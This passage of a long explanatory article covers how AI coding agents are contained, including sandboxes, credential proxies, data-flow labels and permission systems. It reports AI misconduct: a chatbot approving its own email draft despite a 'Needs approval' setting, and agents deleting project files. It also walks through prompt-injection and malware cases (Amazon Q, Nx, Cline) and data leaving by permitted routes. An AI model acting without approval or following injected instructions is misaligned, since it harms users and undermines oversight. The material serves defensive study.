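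That boundary can be a container or a virtual machine. A container gives programs their own view of files and running processes but shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. An attacker may need only one flaw in the shared core to escape a container, but to escape a virtual machine they have to defeat the software that keeps the machines apart. Virtual machines usually use more memory and take longer to start.

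Neither protects the user's documents if he has connected his home folder to it, because the setup script can then read them without escaping.

The agent may still need to log in somewhere, for instance to push code. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code keeps the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox, so a hostile script inside it can't steal them. A proxy checks each request, including which branch it would change, before sending it on to GitHub with the real credentials. The script might still misuse whatever the proxy permits, but only until the session ends, while stolen credentials would work until someone canceled them.

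Users still have to choose which folders, hosts and credentials the agent can use. They can do this once per project, when they aren't in the middle of something else, and without interpreting a command. They are also much less likely to make a catastrophic mistake this way than when approving a single command that runs with their full rights, unless they allow access to everything to stop permission errors.

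### Co-do, an agent in a browser tab

Kinlan, the Google developer advocate, wondered whether the browser's existing sandbox could contain an agent. He built Co-do, an AI file manager that runs entirely in a web page. The user picks a folder, chooses an AI provider and asks for help with the files, such as finding the three most recently edited.

According to Willison, the page relies on three browser features. The File System Access API gives it access to the chosen folder. A content security policy, which lists the addresses the page may contact, lets it connect only to the AI provider. Text-processing programs run as WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers execute in their own sandbox. Willison found the result similar to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general work, which downloads a multi-gigabyte container to get comparable isolation.

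Co-do is safer than an unsandboxed agent because it can do less. It can't start ordinary programs on the user's computer, so it couldn't set up most software projects or run their tests. As far as Willison could tell, only Chrome supported the kind of folder access it needs. He also complains that browser makers barely document one of the features Kinlan used to restrict network access, so it's hard to know how well the restriction holds in different browsers. Kinlan calls Co-do an experiment and offers no warranties.

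The contents of the files also go to the AI provider, because the model can't work on them otherwise. The browser keeps them from everyone else, but the user has to decide whether to trust the provider with them. The user should also keep a copy of the folder, since the browser won't stop the model from mistakenly overwriting files it has permission to change.

### What gets out without breaking out

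A sandbox can work as designed and still let data leave. A domain allow-list restricts which services can receive data, but not which accounts on those services. If a project needs a popular code-hosting site, an attacker may also have an account there, and the data could be sent to it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures that included data leaving by permitted routes.

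A shorter list of allowed domains helps, and a proxy that checks the account or repository as well as the domain helps more. Neither is practical when an agent researches a topic on the open web, because it needs to reach sites nobody could have listed in advance. In that case, it is safer to keep private files out of the session.

Files can also carry an attack out of the sandbox. Suppose the setup script can't reach the user's documents, so it changes one of the project's source files. When the user later runs the project from an ordinary terminal, the altered code runs with his full permissions. Browsers have the same weakness with downloads, since a page can't run a program on the computer but can offer one that the visitor later opens.

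Claude Code guards some files that other programs are likely to run or take instructions from, including editor settings and the terminal's startup files. In auto mode, the agent's edits to these files generally go to the reviewer. The reviewer is also supposed to block changes that would leak secrets when a company's build server later runs the code. But a coding agent has to be able to change at least some of a project's source code, so someone must decide when its work is fit to run outside the sandbox. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most of the hidden defects in such code, so it would be wise to keep running a stranger's project inside the sandbox even after the agent has finished.

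### Labels that travel with the data

A user asks his agent to book a flight and a hotel. The airline needs his passport number, which is in a file on his computer, but the hotel needs only his dates. A sandbox that allows connections to both companies can't stop the agent from giving the hotel his passport number. A data-flow rule can, because it labels the number and checks the label before the agent sends any data.

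Let $R(x)$ be the set of parties that may receive a piece of data $x$. The passport number might have the label {user, airline} and the travel dates {user, airline, hotel}. If the agent combines $x$ and $y$ into a new text $z$, the text may go only to parties that could receive both:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

A message containing the dates and the passport number can go to the airline but not to the hotel. Ordinary software checks whether the recipient may receive the data, so instructions in hostile text can't change the result.

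*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.) describes CaMeL, a system that combines such labels with two models that do separate jobs. The first receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The second reads web pages and extracts facts from them, such as a room price, but has no tools. Text on the hotel's page therefore can't add a step to the plan. If the plan includes sending the hotel a message and the passport number ends up in it, the number's label blocks the message.

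FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, gives each item two labels, one for confidentiality and one for whether its source is trustworthy. The passport number is confidential and trusted, while the hotel's page is public and untrusted. If the planning model read the page directly, FIDES would treat everything the model did next as possibly influenced by the page and refuse consequential actions. To avoid this, it keeps the page's text in a variable that the planning model can refer to but can't read. A separate model can answer narrow questions about the text, such as whether breakfast is included.

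This protection makes agents somewhat less useful. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. The agent with CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Those figures come from older models, so results today may be different. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) note that systems which separate models in this way are hard to keep flexible while a task is running.

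Labels also work poorly for shell commands. A setup script may read hundreds of files and produce one result, and software outside the script can't easily tell which files influenced it. If the system plays it safe and assumes they all did, the result gets the strictest label of any file the script could read, and the agent can hardly send it anywhere. The script can also open its own network connections, which the labels don't cover unless a sandbox forces the traffic through a checkpoint. For coding agents, data-flow rules therefore seem more useful as an addition to a sandbox than as a replacement for one.

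Someone also has to choose the labels. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. It would be too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too lax for someone who never wants an agent to send those details. CaMeL and FIDES build such policies into the system instead of letting each user set them. PRUDENTIA, a later system based on FIDES, lets the user override the policy, but it asks on every query, so the user faces prompts again.

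Software cannot determine from a label when a user wants to make an exception. For example, he may want to send a client a summary of a confidential report, but software that tracks only where the data came from will treat the summary as confidential too. Only the user can decide that the summary is safe to share, and he can do that at a prompt that shows the actual text and the recipient.

### What researchers propose and companies sell

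Michael and Roesner compared 21 systems that let users influence an agent's permissions, most of them from academic papers. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same answer every time. Twelve systems tried to reduce the user's work, eleven had formal rules, and twelve had deterministic enforcement. Of the twelve that tried to reduce the user's work, five also had deterministic enforcement and two also had formal rules, but none had both.

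The count for deterministic enforcement is generous, because it includes three systems that rely on the user's decisions. Software applies a recorded decision the same way each time, even if the decision was careless. None of the 21 projects had proved its enforcement code correct. Michael and Roesner think such proofs would be worth the effort, because that code is a small part of an agent and much of the rest depends on it.

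They also tried five commercial products in late May and early June 2026.

| Product | How it handled permission | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Usually asked, but sometimes approved an action itself | Turn off the automatic approvals without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access, such as to a folder | Withdraw that access within the same session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
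| ChatGPT, agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or refuse individual actions there |
| Codex | Asked, unless the user turned on Auto-review | Use Auto-review for some tools but not others |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling, because Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking even though its setting was "Needs approval". When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's log also showed that the product had marked the action as not requiring approval. A draft does little harm by itself, but a user who has chosen to approve each action will reasonably assume that the chatbot hasn't acted unless it has asked.

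Michael and Roesner's trials were short, and the products they tested change often. Because the code is closed, they could see what the products did but not why. It is also hard to compare these products fairly with research prototypes, which don't have to please millions of customers or work with every app those customers use.

Most of the commercial products let users adjust permissions over time, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems learned from what users allowed and refused but gave them no way to undo what had been learned, so one careless approval could affect later decisions that users never see.

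## What happened in recorded attacks

Attackers have targeted AI coding agents in at least three documented cases since mid-2025. None of the published accounts describes a user seeing a harmful command in an approval prompt and allowing it.

### Three attacks without a prompt

| | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Nx, August 2025 | Cline, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why no prompt appeared | The malicious code failed to run | The malware started the agents with prompts off | The agent worked unattended on a server |
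| What a prompt could have shown | Commands to delete files and cloud resources | A search for private files that nobody had asked for | A command unrelated to sorting bug reports |
| What limited the damage | A programming error | Model refusals, folder limits and faulty setups held back the agents | The attacker installed a legitimate program, and Cline withdrew the package |
| What victims lost | Nothing, according to Amazon | Over 2,000 secrets, about 20,000 files and the privacy of over 6,700 repositories | No data, according to Cline |

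Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's AI coding assistant, available as an extension for Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an intruder added malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it in version 1.84.0. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code would have started Amazon's command-line agent and told it to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the intrusion to an access token with too many permissions and reports that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems.

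The extension had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Only some of those would have received the compromised version before Amazon withdrew it. AWS doesn't say whether the agent would have asked before deleting anything. A confirmation step would have been a weak defence, because an extension runs with the user's rights and the attacker could have had it delete the files directly.

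The attack on Nx, a tool for building software projects, did far more damage. An attacker stole the key for publishing Nx packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, and released versions containing malware. The malware collected access keys from each infected computer and published them on GitHub under the victim's own account. It also looked for a coding agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, started it with approval prompts turned off, and told it to search for other files worth stealing.

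The agents seem to have helped the attacker little. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half of the victims had at least one of the agents installed, and that the agents' search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Google's agent refused less often, but almost a quarter of its searches failed because its default settings limited which folders it could open. In many other cases, the agent looked only in Nx's own folder and returned about 15 harmless files.

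The 20,000 or so leaked files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. The malware also stole keys without needing AI, and exposed those of more than 1,700 users. Someone then used stolen GitHub keys to make over 6,700 private repositories public, and Wiz found thousands more valid credentials in them. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub keys still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that listed them.

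Short summaries can make the agents look more effective than they were. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) describes the malware's use of agents and then reports that 225 victims lost about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files. According to Wiz, the 225 includes only the people who lost files, and most of the secrets were stolen by ordinary means, without the agents.

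One obstacle Wiz lists is that on some machines the user still had to approve Claude Code's no-prompts mode, so the malware couldn't start the agent that way. This worked without anyone having to recognise an attack, because an automated attacker couldn't get past a step that needed a person's answer. It is the closest any of the three cases comes to an approval prompt preventing harm, although it protected only the files that the malware wanted the agent to find.

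A developer who had asked an agent to install or update Nx might also have seen an approval prompt earlier. The prompt would have shown a routine installation of a well-known tool under its real name, so the developer would have had no reason to refuse. Wiz doesn't say how many infections began this way.

The Cline case started with an agent that had no user to approve its actions. In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. It could run shell commands on a server, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report for it to read. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident, that hostile text in a report could have led the agent to run an attacker's commands, which could have given the attacker access to the keys for publishing Cline.

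Security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the weakness on 1 January 2026, but the company didn't act until he made the weakness public on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline withdrew the altered version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems download packages too.

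Rizwan says that the attacker took no user data and that OpenClaw poses no security risk. That description is too favorable, since thousands of people may have received the agent without asking for it. The attacker could have installed malware during the same eight hours, so users avoided worse harm more through luck than through security measures.

It isn't certain that prompt injection played a part. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the key through the agent but doesn't establish that this attacker did. The blog that LWN quotes states as fact that this happened.

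A person watching the agent would have had a good chance of stopping such an attack, because an agent that sorts bug reports has little reason to install anything. But approving each step by hand would defeat the purpose of automating the sorting. Cline removed the agent and decided that any future automation of this sort will be read-only with no shell access, much as browsers limit what a web page can do.

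### Attacks, demonstrations and attempts

Most evidence of how approval prompts fail comes from researchers. GhostApproval and Zenity's conference attacks were demonstrations, and AWS's June 2026 bulletin describes flaws in its coding assistant, not attacks on customers. In a summary of its yearly Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) says its own testers saw approval prompts ignored, or bypassed through false information stored in an agent's memory.

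Microsoft also observed real attacks on AI systems on Azure, its cloud service. Malicious links made up 52% of the attack activity, and abuse of tools and agents made up 12%. Microsoft's summary doesn't give the number of attacks that succeeded or the number that reached an approval prompt. An AI service in the cloud is also a different target from an agent on someone's laptop.

A Microsoft analysis from May 2026 found incidents involving 57 malware families in which the infection started in an AI browser. This doesn't show that the agent was involved, because a person can download malware in an AI browser just as in any other.

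Three cases are too few to show what attackers usually do, and they probably aren't typical. All three involved software that the attacker changed for everyone, so researchers could compare versions and find the malicious part. If one user approves a hostile project's setup script and the script steals his keys, he may never find out how it happened. So the lack of published cases in which a user approved the malicious action is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

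It is also possible that attackers seldom use agents, since malware in a package already runs with the user's rights. In the Nx attack, the malware stole far more on its own than the agents added.

### Why refusals leave no trace

It is hard to find a published case in which a user stopped a real attack by refusing an agent's request, but this may happen without being reported. A refused command does no damage, so there is nothing to investigate. The user may not know that they stopped an attack. If they refused a setup script because they wanted to install the project another way, they would have no reason to tell anyone.

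The agent's maker may have a record of the refusal, but usually can't tell it apart from the many refusals of harmless commands.

The best-documented cases of people refusing an agent's action involve the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 overeager actions, some of which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action. Those refusals may have saved someone's files, but no attacker was involved. Wiz could count the models' refusals in the Nx attack because it had the data the malware published, but nobody has similar data on refusals by people.

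Makers of agents could estimate $f$, the chance that the barrier fails, from real attacks on people doing their own work. When researchers identify a malicious package, as they did with Nx, a maker could look up how many of its users were prompted to install that version and how many refused. The users would need to have agreed to share this data. Some would have refused for unrelated reasons, so the maker would have to compare the refusal rate with the rate for earlier, clean versions.

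### 290 reports of mishandled files

Accidents are much better documented than attacks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about AI agents that mishandled files. Most of the reports came from GitHub, and the others from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports and Codex for 61. A popular agent with a busy public bug tracker will collect more reports, so these counts don't show which product is more dangerous.

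Zhong and colleagues classified 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated ways to attack an agent, and 83 as flaws with no demonstrated harm. They excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports, so they mostly concern accidents and weaknesses and provide little evidence about how people respond to attackers.

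User review contributed to 105 of the reports, or 36%.

| How user review contributed | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user had set the agent to run actions without asking | 80 |
| The prompt didn't give enough information | 31 |
| Either or both | 105 |

The first two rows add up to 111, so at least six reports belong to both. User review also overlaps with other causes, since the model contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218. For example, an agent may delete the wrong folder because the model misunderstood the request, the software had no rule against it, and the user had turned off approval prompts.

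In most of the 105 reports, users had not reviewed the agent's actions. Zhong and colleagues think users turned off approval prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session. One Cursor user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Sandboxes caused some of the same frustration. When a command failed inside a sandbox, the agent's software offered to rerun it outside, and repeated offers led some users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

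In one of the 31 reports of uninformative prompts, the prompt showed a short, routine-looking command that ran whatever code a setup file contained, similar to the hostile setup script. Other prompts showed so much code that few people could have worked out what it would do.

The 36% figure can't be read as the failure rate of user review, because nobody knows how many requests users reviewed in the same two years. The study also included only reports that described harm, a way to attack, or a flaw, so a case where an agent asked to delete the wrong folder and the user refused would normally not appear. Classifying the reports also involved some judgment. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

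Among reported harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved files that nobody could fully recover, and another 29% took considerable effort to repair. In 42% of cases, the harm went beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. Most users noticed straight away, but about one in six noticed late or not at all. The cases that went unnoticed typically involved stolen credentials.

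Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that changes what users are asked to approve. It lets an agent's commands run but keeps their changes to files separate until the user accepts them at the end. It interrupts the user only when a command tries to reach something sensitive, and it names the file. If the hostile setup script ran under YoloFS, the user would see that a setup script wanted to read his private keys, which is much easier to judge than the script's name.

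With the YoloFS file system, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer decisions from the user, and agents succeeded as often as without it. Eleven tasks is a very small sample, and users can still give the wrong answer when prompted about a secret.

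### When Microsoft took away the enable button

Microsoft Office macros are an older example of users giving a stranger's code their own permissions with one click. A macro is a small program inside a document. For years, Office opened downloaded documents with macros turned off and showed a yellow bar with a button to enable them. Criminals emailed documents that contained malicious macros and told readers to click the button, for example by claiming that the text was protected and wouldn't display otherwise.

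In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. The new warning bar links to an explanation but has no button to enable macros. Users can still unblock a file, but they have to do it in the file's properties, outside the document. Microsoft began introducing the change in April, withdrew it briefly in July after complaints, and resumed it later that month.

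Proofpoint, which tracks criminal email campaigns, found that the number of campaigns using macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. By early 2023 macros had almost disappeared from its data. Criminals largely stopped relying on the button that enables macros once it was being removed. They had used it for years, so enough people must have been clicking it to make the effort worthwhile.

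But attackers kept targeting people. Over the same months, Proofpoint counted nearly 175% more campaigns that used archives, disk images and Windows shortcut files instead. The two percentages can't be compared directly because they start from different totals. In a hypothetical case, if there were 300 macro campaigns and 100 of the others at the start, a 66% fall and a 175% rise would leave 102 and 275, so the total would drop only from 400 to 377.

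Proofpoint's figures also count campaigns rather than victims, and the new methods may have worked less well than the old one. The blocking did not cause the whole decline. Many Office users didn't have it yet in June 2022, and Microsoft had separately turned off an older type of Excel macro by default at the start of the year. Some criminals probably changed methods because they read the announcement.

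Agent makers would find it harder to copy Microsoft's change. Few people need a macro from a stranger's email, so Microsoft could block nearly all of them without disrupting much work. But programmers run strangers' setup scripts all the time, so an agent that refused them all would be of little use for setting up projects. The comparison is a better argument for running such scripts in a sandbox by default than for blocking them.

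### ClickFix

Criminals have since developed ClickFix, an attack that needs no approval button. A web page shows a fake error message or a fake test to check that the visitor is human, then tells the visitor to paste a command into a system window outside the browser. If the visitor follows the instructions, the command installs malware, often a program that steals passwords and login cookies.

Unlike the BlueMoon exploit kit, ClickFix doesn't need a flaw in the browser or in Windows. The browser's sandbox works as designed, but the visitor copies the command out of it and runs it himself. The command then has his permissions, just like a command he approves for an unsandboxed agent.

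ClickFix accounted for 47% of initial break-ins in Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, according to Dr. Web's *Microsoft warnt*. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don't Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* repeated the figure in September 2026 but described it more narrowly as a share of the attacks in Microsoft's notifications, so it is not a share of all attacks.

Microsoft's newer report covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft (2026) includes ClickFix in its main findings as one of the ways attackers still exploit people, but gives no percentage for it. The closest published figures are for broader categories.

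| Microsoft's 2026 figure | Share | Why it doesn't measure ClickFix |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at a first break-in through users running something harmful, valid accounts, social engineering or phishing | 73.3% | Combines four methods, including logins with stolen passwords |
| Intrusions that began with phishing | 23%, up from 7% | A phishing message may lead to a ClickFix page or to something else |
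| Incidents that began with other social engineering | 7%, down from 15% | May or may not include ClickFix |

The first figure comes from InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), the second from Help Net Security, and the third from Infosecurity Magazine. The fall in social engineering could equally reflect a decline in ClickFix or the way investigators sort their cases. The phishing figure, at least, covers only intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, whereas the 47% came from notifications, so the two shouldn't be treated as one trend.

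Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* reports that another company, the security firm ReliaQuest, found ClickFix to be the leading way of delivering malware between March and May 2026.

As with macros, attackers changed their approach when one route became harder. After Apple added a warning to the Mac's Terminal for pasted commands that look malicious, attackers began directing people to another app. On Windows, security software got better at recognising attacks through the Run box. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns ClickFix attacks targeting Windows Terminal to trick users* describes a campaign, which Microsoft saw from February 2026, in which attackers directed people to Windows Terminal instead.

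Victims of ClickFix attacks open a window, paste a command and run it because they believe they are solving a problem. This makes it doubtful that a few extra steps would protect an agent's user from a bad decision. The steps for unblocking a macro probably deterred criminals partly because easier methods were available.

The figures still don't show that most people who see the false message fall for it. Nobody reports how many close the page instead, for the same reason that nobody counts refused prompts. An attack can be among the most common in the world even if nearly everyone refuses it. If a million people saw such pages and one in 1,000 ran the command, Microsoft could count the 1,000 infected computers but would have no record of the 999,000 people who didn't run it.

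ReliaQuest recommends training people not to paste commands from web pages, and suggests that companies restrict access to the program windows where those commands would run. Restricting access works even when the training fails, and most office workers would hardly notice it. It is much less practical for programmers, who need the terminal every day and are the most likely to run a coding agent in it.
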